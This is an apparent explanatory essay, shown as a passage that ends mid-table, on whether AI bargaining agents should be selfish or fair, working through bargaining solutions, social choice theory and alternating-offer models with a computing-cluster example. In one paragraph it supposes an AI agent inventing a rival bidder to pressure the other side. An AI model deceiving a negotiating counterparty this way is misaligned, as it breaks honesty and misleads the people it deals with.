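# Fairness and self-interest in AI bargaining agents

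## What does it mean for a bargaining agent to be fair or selfish?

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates on someone's behalf over matters such as the price of a used bicycle, the terms of a supply contract, or the use of a shared resource. Agents that run on large language models can now negotiate in ordinary written conversation and close the deal. Whoever builds or deploys one has to decide whether it should seek the most it can get for its user or a deal that is in some sense fair to both sides. Two bodies of theory help to state that choice precisely. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, deals with how parties divide the gains from an agreement, and social choice theory deals with how a group can reach a decision or rank its options based on its members' preferences.

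The choice recently stopped being hypothetical. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, had Claude agents trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, with no human intervention once negotiations began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that policy and legal frameworks for such agents do not exist yet. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, calls a rise in real-world dealings between agents imminent, though this is a forecast from a company that sells the models.

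### Principal, agent and designer

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents may do to markets, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a shopper who sends out an assistant or a platform whose agent deals with shoppers. The agent is the software that negotiates. The designer is the firm that makes the agent, either by building on its own large general-purpose model, as Anthropic and OpenAI can, or by adapting someone else's.

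It matters whether the principal or the designer sets the agent's objective. A principal can tell an agent to bargain hard, but the designer has already decided how far the agent will comply and what it will do if the principal gives no instructions. The designer may also have supplied the agents for both parties.

A selfish bargaining agent tries to maximize only its own principal's payoff. The software need not have any interests of its own, and most people would call a lawyer who behaved the same way loyal. Economists have traditionally worried about human agents who do have their own interests, such as an estate agent who would rather sell quickly than well, and who need a contract that discourages shirking. Shahidi and colleagues treat this concern as one part of a wider design problem, which is to find out what the principal wants and then make sure the agent acts on it.

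Principals cannot spell out everything they care about, and an agent can misread what they do say. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's staff. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. So even a perfectly selfish agent acts on an estimate of its principal's interests, which is sometimes rough.

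### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950), gives the standard formal statement of what negotiators face. It considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Having more than one option creates the difficulty, because if there were only one worthwhile deal, the two would simply take it. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Jack owns a pen that he values at 1 and Bill values at 10, and Bill owns a book that he values at 2 and Jack values at 4. If they swap, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. But they own other things too, and other swaps would produce other pairs of gains, so they have to settle on one.

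A bargaining problem therefore consists of a set of possible deals and a disagreement point. Each deal is written as a pair of payoffs, which measure how much the deal is worth to each party. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Nash set both of these payoffs to zero, so that every payoff measures a gain over having no deal.

Most of what follows uses one small example. Two firms, A and B, must agree on how to divide 100 hours of time on a computing cluster. If they don't agree, neither can use the cluster and both get 0. A makes a profit of 1 from each hour it uses, and B makes 0.5, in the same unit of money. B can use at most 80 hours. The firms cannot pay each other for hours.

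| Hours to A | Hours to B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 66⅔ |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

All five deals are Pareto-efficient: no other possible deal makes one firm better off without making the other worse off. On a graph with A's payoff along the bottom and B's up the side, the efficient deals form a straight line from (100, 0) to (20, 40). Each hour that A gives up costs it 1 and brings B 0.5, so every point on the line satisfies the equation

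A's payoff + 2 × B's payoff = 100.

The line stops at (20, 40) because B has no use for more than 80 hours. If B took 90 hours, the payoffs would be (10, 40), and A could have had ten more without lowering B's payoff. Deals that leave useful hours idle are also wasteful and lie below the line. Nash also lets the parties agree on a lottery. A coin toss between the two ends of the line gives an expected (60, 20), which is already on the line, so lotteries add nothing here, though they matter when the goods can't be divided.

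The surplus is what the parties gain together from a deal, compared with no deal. In this example, its size depends on how the hours are split. It is 100 if A takes all of them and only 60 if B takes its full 80, so any change in B's favour also shrinks the total. If payments were allowed, A would take all the hours and pay B some of the proceeds. The surplus would then be 100 in every efficient deal, and the firms would argue only about the size of the payment. (For cases like this, Nash's theory gives both sides the same money profit, here 50 each.) Many real negotiations do allow payments, but the example rules them out because the differences between ideas of fairness are easier to see without them.

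The talks can also fail, which is called an impasse. Both firms then get 0, even though any division that gives each of them some hours would have been better for both.

### The selfish objective

A's selfish agent scores each deal only by A's payoff, so its favourite is (100, 0). B's selfish agent scores each deal only by B's payoff, which reaches its maximum of 40 at 80 hours. B's agent is selfish but not spiteful, so it is indifferent about who gets the other 20 hours.

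A selfish agent does not always demand the best deal for A, because B can refuse and leave A with nothing. Suppose A's agent estimates that B would accept a proposal of 90 hours for A with probability one half, and a proposal of 60 hours with probability nine tenths. The first offer is worth 45 hours on average and the second 54, so a purely selfish agent makes the second. This makes it hard to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, since a moderate offer could reflect either concern for the other side or an attempt to avoid refusal.

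### What "fair" can mean

People may call a negotiator fair because of what it values, the deal it wants, or how it behaves while bargaining.

The simplest way to make an agent value the other side's payoff is to give that payoff a weight. A's agent then scores a deal by A's payoff plus *w* times B's payoff, where *w* = 0 is the selfish agent and *w* = 1 counts both firms equally. A weight of 1 does not lead to anything like an even split. Each hour that moves from A to B changes the score by −1 + 0.5*w*, which is negative when *w* is below 2, so A's agent still prefers all 100 hours for A. B's agent with a weight of 1 prefers that deal too, even though it leaves B with nothing. As *w* passes a critical value (2 for A's agent, 0.5 for B's), the preferred deal switches from giving the agent's own firm all the hours to giving the other firm all of them, and no fixed weight makes a deal in between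 the single best one. The preferred deal would change more gradually if the weight grew as the other side's payoff shrank.

Alternatively, the designer can choose the agent's target deal directly. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one deal, given the possible deals and the disagreement point, and a fair agent of this type aims for that deal. If the rule is equal payoffs, the agent proposes 33⅓ hours for A and 66⅔ for B, whichever firm it represents. It would refuse if B asked for all 80 hours, whereas an agent for A with a weight above 2 would agree.

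Bargaining solutions rest on different premises, so calling the selected deal fair already takes a position. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he meant what two people could rationally expect from each other if they were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's tastes completely. That is closer to a prediction about evenly matched opponents than to a claim about what anyone deserves, whereas other solutions start from openly moral premises.

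Fairness as conduct concerns how the agent reaches a deal, for example whether it avoids lying or keeps its promises. A designer can write such rules down, and *Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, includes one about honesty. As quoted in the forum post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, the rule is that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", though it may keep its opinions to itself. "Anyone" includes the opponent in a negotiation as well as the user.

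An agent's conduct and its objective can vary independently. An agent for A might open by asking for 95 hours, truthfully state that each one is worth 1 to A, decline to reveal the least it would accept, and concede slowly until B settles for 15. This agent is honest but selfish, because it has told no lies and has treated B's interests only as an obstacle. An agent can also pursue a fair objective dishonestly. If A's agent aims at equal payoffs and B's agent insists on 80 hours, A's agent might invent a rival bidder to bring B down to 66⅔, using fraud to reach the deal that the equal-payoff rule selects.

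The versions also differ in what an agent has to know. A's agent can refrain from lying without knowing anything about B, but it needs to know B's payoffs to apply a weight or a bargaining solution. Nash assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs. In most markets, though, B's payoffs are private information that only B can observe, so A's agent has to guess them or rely on what B tells it.

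### Ranking outcomes for a group

Someone who advises A in a negotiation ranks deals by A's preferences and considers B's only to predict which offers B will accept. Social choice theorists instead study how to combine several people's preferences into one collective ordering of the alternatives from better to worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. They would call a selfish agent's objective a dictatorship, meaning a ranking that follows one member of the group whatever the others prefer. A dictatorship would be a terrible rule for a group, but it may be acceptable as the objective of one of two negotiators, since the other side also has an agent and can refuse to sign.

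The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the method must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, and make nobody a dictator. Arrow's result assumes that the method uses only individual rankings. Theorists who followed the economist Amartya Sen avoid the impossibility by also comparing how well off different people are or how much they gain.

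Such comparisons make it possible to use welfare functions, which are rules that score an outcome from the payoffs of everyone counted. Two familiar welfare functions are the sum of the payoffs and the minimum payoff. For the machine time, (100, 0) has the highest sum and (33⅓, 33⅓) has the highest minimum.

Both answers depend on the common unit. Suppose we recorded B's payoff on a different scale, so that an hour counted as 5 instead of 0.5. B's preferences would not change, and neither would the bargaining problem in Nash's sense, because he defines each person's utilities only up to multiplication by a positive number. Yet the sum would now favour giving B its full 80 hours, with a score of 420 against 100. The sum makes sense only if we can compare the parties' gains, and the minimum only if we can compare their payoff levels. Such comparisons are fairly straightforward for two firms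 that count profits, but not for people. The encyclopedia gives the example of two diners, one content with cheap food and the other satisfied only by caviar, and it is far from obvious that fairness means bringing both to the same level of satisfaction.

Ranking outcomes for a group also differs from negotiating for one of its members. A welfare function ranks outcomes as if somebody could impose the best one, but a deal requires both sides to agree. The sum rule ranks (100, 0) highest, but that outcome gives B only what it would get without a deal, so B has no reason to agree to it. A bargaining solution accounts for each side's ability to refuse a deal by taking the disagreement point as one of its inputs.

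## Which split is the fair one?

An instruction to aim for a fair deal does not specify how many hours A's agent should ask for. Economists have proposed several bargaining solutions, each of which can reasonably be called fair. For the two firms that share the computing cluster, A's share ranges from a third of the hours to all of them depending on the solution, so the instruction is incomplete until someone picks one.

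### Four rules

In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are A's and B's payoffs from a deal, and *a₀* and *b₀* are their payoffs at the disagreement point, both zero to begin with. As before, every efficient deal satisfies *a* + 2*b* = 100, and A's payoff equals its number of hours.

The utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest sum, *a* + *b*, which is (100, 0).

The Nash solution, introduced in 1950, is the deal with the largest product of gains, (*a* − *a₀*) × (*b* − *b₀*). On the efficient line this product is (100 − 2*b*) × *b*, which peaks at *b* = 25. There, each firm gets 50 hours and the payoffs are (50, 25). Moving one more hour to B would lower A's gain by 2% and raise B's by 2%. Anywhere else on the line, some small transfer of hours would raise one firm's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's.

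Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that also takes account of the best each party could hope for. A firm's best payoff here means the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal, which is 100 for A and 40 for B. The rule gives both firms the same fraction of their best possible gain:

(*a* − *a₀*) / (A's best − *a₀*) = (*b* − *b₀*) / (B's best − *b₀*).

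The largest payoffs that satisfy this equation are (55.6, 22.2), and each firm then gets about 56% of its best.

The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both firms the same gain and makes it as large as possible, so that *a* − *a₀* = *b* − *b₀*. Here the payoffs are (33.3, 33.3). Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts equality of gain with equality of sacrifice, under which both firms fall short of their best payoff by the same amount. Each firm would then fall 26.7 short, with payoffs of (73.3, 13.3). Two fair agents can therefore disagree if their designers chose different rules.

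Now suppose A could earn 20 on rented machines if the talks failed, so that *a₀* = 20. The product of gains becomes (80 − 2*b*) × *b*, which peaks at *b* = 20, and the Nash solution moves to (60, 20). The option to rent machines gains A 10 hours, even though A never uses it.

| Rule | How it chooses | Payoffs if A has no alternative | Payoffs if A has an alternative worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | (100, 0) | (100, 0) |
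| Nash | Largest product of gains | (50, 25) | (60, 20) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the best possible gain | (55.6, 22.2) | (60, 20) |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | (33.3, 33.3) | (46.7, 26.7) |

### What each rule guarantees

Theorists compare such rules by their general properties, which they call axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the main axioms and points out that one may suit some kinds of negotiation but not others.

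Efficiency and symmetry cause little dispute. An efficient rule always picks a Pareto-efficient deal. A symmetric rule gives both parties the same payoff whenever their positions are interchangeable. Independence of units means the chosen deal stays the same if B's payoffs are measured in cents instead of dollars.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep choosing the same deal when other deals are removed. (Arrow's theorem uses a different condition with the same name.) Monotonicity, in the version that Kalai and Smorodinsky use, requires that adding new deals not make B worse off if A's best payoff stays the same, and likewise with the firms reversed.

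Nash proved that only his rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and both kinds of independence. The machine-time example shows how the proof works. Measuring B's payoffs in units half as large makes an hour count as 1 for each firm. If B could also use all 100 hours, the firms' positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would require 50 hours each. B's actual 80-hour limit removes only deals that give B more than 80 hours, so the even split is still available and the rule must keep it. In the original units, the payoffs are (50, 25).

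Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the axiom behind that last step. Without the 80-hour limit, B's best payoff would be 50 and their rule would also choose (50, 25). With the limit, B gets 5.6 fewer hours because it could not have used more than 80, even though it was never going to receive that many. This looks arbitrary to anyone who thinks only the realistic deals should count, but fair to someone who thinks a party's claim depends on how much it stood to gain.

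Nash's rule is awkward too, because it violates monotonicity. Suppose B installs new software and now earns 0.8 per hour on its first 30 hours and 0.32 per hour on the next 50. B still earns 40 from 80 hours, and earns more than before from any smaller number. Yet the Nash solution moves from (50, 25) to (70, 24), so B is slightly worse off for being more productive. The Nash solution gives B only 30 hours because one more would add 1.3% to B's gain but take 1.4% from A's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead moves from (55.6, 22.2) to (64.4, 25.8), and both firms benefit.

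Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only their rule satisfies monotonicity along with efficiency, symmetry and independence of units. A rule that satisfied all five axioms would therefore have to match both their rule and Nash's. No such rule exists, because the two give different deals for the machine time.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Independence of units | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonicity |
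|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "mostly" is needed because strict equality can waste resources. If B could use only 50 hours, its payoff could be at most 25, so equal gains would mean (25, 25). A would then get 25 hours, B would get 50, and the other 25 would go unused. The obvious fix is to give A the unused hours, but then the gains are no longer equal.

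All four rules depend only on payoffs. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this because two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and disagreement point get the same result, however much they differ otherwise. For example, it doesn't matter whether A paid for the cluster or someone once promised B half the hours, unless those facts change what the firms earn with or without a deal.

### Comparing one party's gain with another's

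In economics, an interpersonal comparison of utility weighs one person's gain against another's. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require this comparison, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* presents the usual argument that a rule cannot be comparing the parties if each party's units of utility can be changed separately without affecting the outcome.

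Rachmilevitch and Mariotti give different reasons for a rule not to compare the two sides' gains. Rachmilevitch suggests reading independence of units as a principle of justice, according to which your share should not depend on how intensely the other side wants the thing. If B's profit rose from 0.5 to 2 per hour, the Nash solution would still give each firm 50 hours, whereas the utilitarian rule would now give B 80. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, thinks an arbitrator should ideally take such differences into account. If the arbitrator knew that one man gains twice as much from playing his trumpet as another gains from playing his drums, that should affect how long each may play. Mariotti avoids comparisons because he thinks an arbitrator will rarely be able to find out whose gain is greater, even though there are facts about it.

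An agent that needs to compare the parties' gains could measure each gain by what that party would pay for it. This suits firms but works badly for people of unequal wealth, since someone who would pay 500 for a bicycle may want it less than someone who can spare only 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes a similar criticism of policy tests based on whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. Such tests typically favour the rich, who can pay more for what they want.

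Another method is to rescale each party's payoffs to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and then add them up. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* describes this as a way to fix the plain sum, which the parties can manipulate by declaring their payoffs on a larger scale. Rescaling reverses the answer for the machine time, because an hour is worth 1% of A's best payoff but 1.25% of B's. B now gets its full 80 hours, and the payoffs are (20, 40). This method assumes that A's best outcome and B's best outcome are equally good, which we can't determine from any fact about the two firms.

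Rescaling is nonetheless common in software, where it can look like a technicality. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations* (Delft University of Technology), Rubio Bizcaino (2022) scaled every agent's payoffs from 0 to 1 before simulating negotiations over seven issues. Rubio Bizcaino concluded that the most consistent measure of fairness was the distance between the final deal and the bargaining solutions. One of the reference points was the largest sum of payoffs, which depends on the scaling.

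An agent could also try to judge directly how much a deal matters to each person, from what they say and how they live. But Anthropic's book-trading agents often misjudged even the order of their own users' preferences, and comparing two people also requires knowing how strong their preferences are.

For an agent that cannot make the comparison with any confidence, the Nash solution is a sensible compromise. Rachmilevitch reports that, in two-party bargaining, it is the only rule that is independent of units, does not jump when the problem changes slightly, and always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. This assumes that ties for the largest total payoff are broken suitably. The guarantee holds whatever the right units turn out to be, but with three or more parties, no rule that is independent of units can provide it.

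### Should a strong outside option earn a bigger share?

When A acquired an alternative worth 20, the Nash solution moved 10 hours from B to A. This makes sense as a prediction, because A now has less to lose if the talks fail. Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), objected to treating the Nash solution as a justification. When jobs are scarce, workers may accept terrible wages because they could starve without a contract. Correctly predicting those wages does not show that they are right. John Rawls took a similar view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

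A party that fears ending up with nothing can get even less. Nash derived payoffs from people's choices between gambles, so the payoffs reflect attitudes to risk as well as tastes. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union. The tariff can range from 0 to 1, and the country wants it high while the Union wants it low. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution is 0.5. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Poor people often have good reason to avoid gambles, which is another reason both rules may give them less.

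A's ability to refuse any deal worth less than 20 does not explain why it should now get 60 hours, because (50, 25) already gave it much more than 20. A more convincing defense of the extra hours is that A built its alternative, so B has no claim on the 20 and only the gains above it are up for division. This seems right for two firms that each had a fair chance to find other machines, but wrong for Sen's workers, whose low payoff without a deal is just hunger.

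The objection to Nash's rule also applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, which measure gains from the disagreement point and give A more once it has an alternative. Of the four rules, only the utilitarian one, which already gave A everything, is unaffected by the alternative.

Whether Nash's axioms have anything to do with fairness is a separate dispute. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Mariotti quotes, says that writers who read them as criteria for fair arbitration misunderstand Nash's motives. Trockel (2005) suggests that any fairness in the solution must lie in the preferences of an imagined planner who wants the largest product of payoffs. Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but uses a different argument to defend the solution as a fair one for an arbitrator to impose.

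Mariotti starts from a weak test of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Suppose two people's payoffs are on a common scale. A deal fails the test if some other available deal would leave both people better off, possibly after they swap payoffs. Allowing the swap makes the test impartial, because it no longer matters which person gets which payoff. An arbitrator who does not know the right scale wants a rule that passes the test on every possible scale. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only rule independent of units that does this.

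The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal of (55.6, 22.2) fails the test if the arbitrator later learns that one unit of B's payoff is worth 2.25 of A's. On the common scale, the deal was worth 55.6 to A and 50 to B. Giving A 50.2 hours and B 49.8 would have been worth 50.2 to A and 56 to B, so both the lower and the higher payoff would have been larger. The Nash solution can never fail in this way. Swapping two payoffs leaves their product unchanged, and changing the units multiplies every product by the same number. A deal that beat the Nash solution on the test would therefore have had a larger product from the start, and Nash's rule would have chosen it.

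This is a good answer to Binmore, but I don't think it answers Sen. Mariotti applies the test to gains above the disagreement point, so his arbitrator accepts that point however the parties arrived at it. A designer who agrees with Sen could keep Nash's formula and replace the actual no-deal payoffs with a fair starting point, which someone would then have to choose.

### Harsanyi's sum and Rawls's worst off

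The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximizing the sum of utilities in the 1950s. He proposed judging an arrangement as if one had an equal chance of being anyone affected by it. A rational person in that position would choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. Because the chances are equal, expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities, and the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest sum. Someone with an even chance of owning either firm would expect 50 from (100, 0), 37.5 from (50, 25) and 33.3 from (33.3, 33.3), so they would give A all the hours.

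Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not rely on imagining oneself in other people's places. If each individual's preferences and the group's ranking all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so choosing equal weights still requires comparing different people's utilities.

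The figures above are profits, though, and Harsanyi's argument is about utility. An extra 10 usually matters more to an owner who has little. If each owner's utility were the square root of the firm's profit, the sum of utilities would be largest at (66.7, 16.7). If it were the logarithm of profit, the sum would be largest at (50, 25), which is also the Nash solution, because maximizing the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian who favours equal incomes because extra money matters more to people with less has no objection to inequality as such. The preference for equality depends on how much people in fact benefit from additional income.

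Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing what position they would occupy, but he denied that they would treat the choice as a gamble with equal odds. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position and accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Economists turned this into the rule of maximizing the lowest payoff, which selects (33.3, 33.3). As the encyclopedia notes, they were slow to realize that Rawls's principle applies to primary goods, not utilities. Primary goods are what people need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, so an agent that followed Rawls would not have to measure anyone's satisfaction. Rawls also meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society and did not extend it to single contracts.

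Priority for the worst off and the egalitarian solution pick the same deal in the original example, but they can differ. When A has an alternative worth 20, the egalitarian solution moves to (46.7, 26.7), while the deal with the highest minimum payoff is still (33.3, 33.3). The difference grows if the agent considers the parties' wealth outside the deal. If B were a rich company and A a struggling one, A would remain worse off however they split the hours, so priority for the worst off would give A all 100. This is also the utilitarian deal, but for a different reason. An agent that applies priority for the worst off this way has to know far more about both parties' circumstances than it needs to divide the gains from one contract.

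### Envy and indivisible goods

Another standard of fairness is that a division should be envy-free, meaning that neither party would rather have the other's share. Each party judges both shares by its own values, so this standard requires no comparison of utilities between them. The only envy-free way to divide all the machine hours is 50 each, because a firm with fewer hours would prefer the other's share. The Nash solution gives the same division when A has no alternative, but when A has an alternative worth 20, it gives A 60 hours and B 40, so B would prefer A's share.

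Envy is harder to avoid when the goods can't be divided. If two people must share a bicycle and a lamp and both prefer the bicycle, whoever gets the lamp will envy the other. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Here, removing the bicycle is enough. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016), showed that choosing a split that maximizes the product of the parties' total values meets this standard without wasting anything, assuming a bundle is worth the sum of its items.

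In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them. Nash's solution has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, while Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. By each owner's own values, Bill's possessions rise from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11, gains of 12 and 5. Neither envies the other, because Bill values Jack's new bundle at only 10 and Jack values Bill's at 5. The same allocation also has the largest product of total values, 24 × 11 = 264, so Nash's solution would be the same even if nobody had owned the objects beforehand.

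The utilitarian rule is less reliable here. The highest possible sum of values is 36, and one way to reach it is to give Bill everything except the book. Bill then has 32 and Jack has 4, which is less than the 6 he started with, so Jack would do better to refuse the trade.

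## Can selfish agents reach good outcomes if the rules of bargaining are right?

A lawyer's loyalty to one client is easier to accept because the other side has a lawyer too and the court's procedure is supposed to produce a just result. Defenders of selfish bargaining agents can similarly argue that if the rules of negotiation are good, each agent can look after its own principal, and nobody has to teach it what a fair split is or trust it to judge the other side's needs. Bargaining theory supports this argument, but mainly when the two sides know a lot about each other.

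### Alternating offers

For years economists tended to think that the division of a surplus depended on a vague "bargaining ability", according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Rubinstein, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), got a definite answer by specifying the bargaining rules. Two players divide a sum of 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer one round later. They take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds.

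Each round of delay shrinks the players' payoffs, multiplying player 1's by a discount factor *d₁* and player 2's by *d₂*, both between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now, so a more patient player has a higher factor.

Rubinstein looked for a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon at any point in the talks. This requirement rules out empty threats. Player 2 may threaten to refuse anything below 80%, but player 1 can ignore this if player 2 would do better by accepting less.

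Suppose player 1 keeps *x* whenever it makes the offer, and player 2 keeps *y* whenever it does. If player 2 rejects an offer, it gets *y* one round later, which is worth *d₂y* now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly *d₂y* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *d₂y*. The same reasoning for player 2 gives *y* = 1 − *d₁x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives player 1's share:

*x* = (1 − *d₂*) / (1 − *d₁d₂*).

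Player 2 accepts at once, so the players waste nothing on delay.

No other pair of strategies can lead to a different split. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *m* be the least that player 1 can get when it proposes, and *M* the most that player 2 can get when it proposes. Player 2 will accept any offer above *d₂M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d₂M*. Player 1 can always refuse and get at least *m* a round later, so *M* is at most 1 − *d₁m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least the share given by the formula. The same argument with the players swapped shows that player 1 can't get more than that share.

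If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 53% and player 2 gets 47%. Player 1 gets slightly more because it moves first, and player 2 would have to wait a round to make its own offer. This is close to the best case for using selfish agents, because two agents with no concern for each other agree immediately and split the money almost evenly.

The even split depends on equal patience. If player 1's discount factor is 0.95 and player 2's is 0.9, player 1 gets 69%, and would still get 66% if it moved second. The split is even more unequal when each round costs a fixed amount. If two players divide a dollar and each round costs player 1 one cent and player 2 two cents, player 1 gets the whole dollar. If the costs are reversed, player 1 gets one cent.

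Patience usually has little to do with merit. A company with cash in the bank can wait longer for a deal than someone who has to pay rent on Friday, so people who do badly because of a weak disagreement point may also lose out because they are in a hurry. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is.

The model also gives a definite answer only under certain conditions. If each round of bargaining costs both players the same fixed amount, many outcomes are possible, including some in which they turn down offers and lose money through delay. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that several equilibria are also possible if the players' earnings during the talks depend on how they treat each other, as when a union decides each week whether to strike.

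Indivisible units of money cause another problem. If the players must divide a dollar into whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99, every possible division is an equilibrium, so theory predicts very little about the split. Binmore and colleagues thought such cases unusual, but they had street markets and bazaars in mind. Software agents that answer each other within a second lose almost nothing by waiting a round, so they could easily meet this condition.

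People don't follow the model exactly either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* used players with unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To fit the data, the researchers had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers. A selfish agent that holds out for 69% against a person may therefore get no deal.

### How haggling leads to the Nash solution

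Two selfish agents can arrive at the deal that Nash derived from axioms. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, if one measures the payoffs and the disagreement point correctly. This result is part of the Nash program, which tries to connect axioms about deals with models of how people bargain. Serrano (2004) surveys the program in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*.

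For example, if the two firms that share the computing cluster both have a discount factor of 0.9 and A makes the first offer, A gets 52.6 of the 100 hours. With a factor of 0.99 it gets 50.3, and as the factor approaches 1 the division approaches 50 hours each, which is the Nash solution. B can't use more than 80 hours, but this doesn't affect the division because neither firm would propose giving B that many. This kind of bargaining doesn't lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which does depend on the limit.

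If the firms differ in patience, shorter rounds remove the advantage of moving first but not of being patient. With the same discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, if the firms exchange many quick offers in the time one round used to take, the more patient firm gets about 67%, whoever starts.

Choosing the right disagreement point matters a great deal when accounting for A's alternative, the rented machines worth 20 hours. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky considered two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that the talks collapse. If the talks may collapse by accident after any refusal, leaving A to rent the machines, the disagreement point is (20, 0) and A gets 60 hours. But if A can rent the machines only by choosing to walk away, and both firms are equally patient, the alternative has no effect on the split. A's threat to leave isn't credible because it would give up about 50 hours to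 get 20.

Binmore and colleagues state the general result for bargaining over a sum of money. An outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the party would have got by staying, and then the party gets roughly what the option is worth. If A's alternative were worth 60 hours, A would get about 60. This partly answers the objection that Nash's rule rewards threats, because selfish agents who bargain face to face will ignore many of them. The result doesn't help someone who has no alternative and can't easily wait.

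Even here, a small change to the rules about leaving can change the outcome. In the face-to-face version, a party whose offer is refused must hear one more offer before it can leave. Shaked found that if the party can instead leave immediately, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes a threat that the offer is final. The designer of a platform for agents has to decide when an agent may leave, and that choice could unintentionally shift money between the parties.

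### Many agents and many goods

Selfish trading can also lead to a good outcome when several agents exchange several items and can pay each other. Tuomas Sandholm proved in 1998 that trades which benefit everyone involved will eventually produce the allocation with the highest total value. Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2006), in *How Equitable is Rational Negotiation?*, explain why, using a result by Ulle Endriss, Nicolas Maudet and colleagues. A deal raises total value exactly when some set of payments would leave everyone in the deal better off. If the total rises, payments can divide the gain so that everyone benefits. Because payments cancel out, everyone can gain only if the total rises. Each deal therefore raises the total, and since the number of possible allocations is finite, trading must end. It ends only when no deal can raise the total.

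Suppose Ann owns a bicycle, a lamp and a desk, and Ben and Cy have only cash. Each person values a group of items at the sum of their values for each item.

| | Bicycle | Lamp | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
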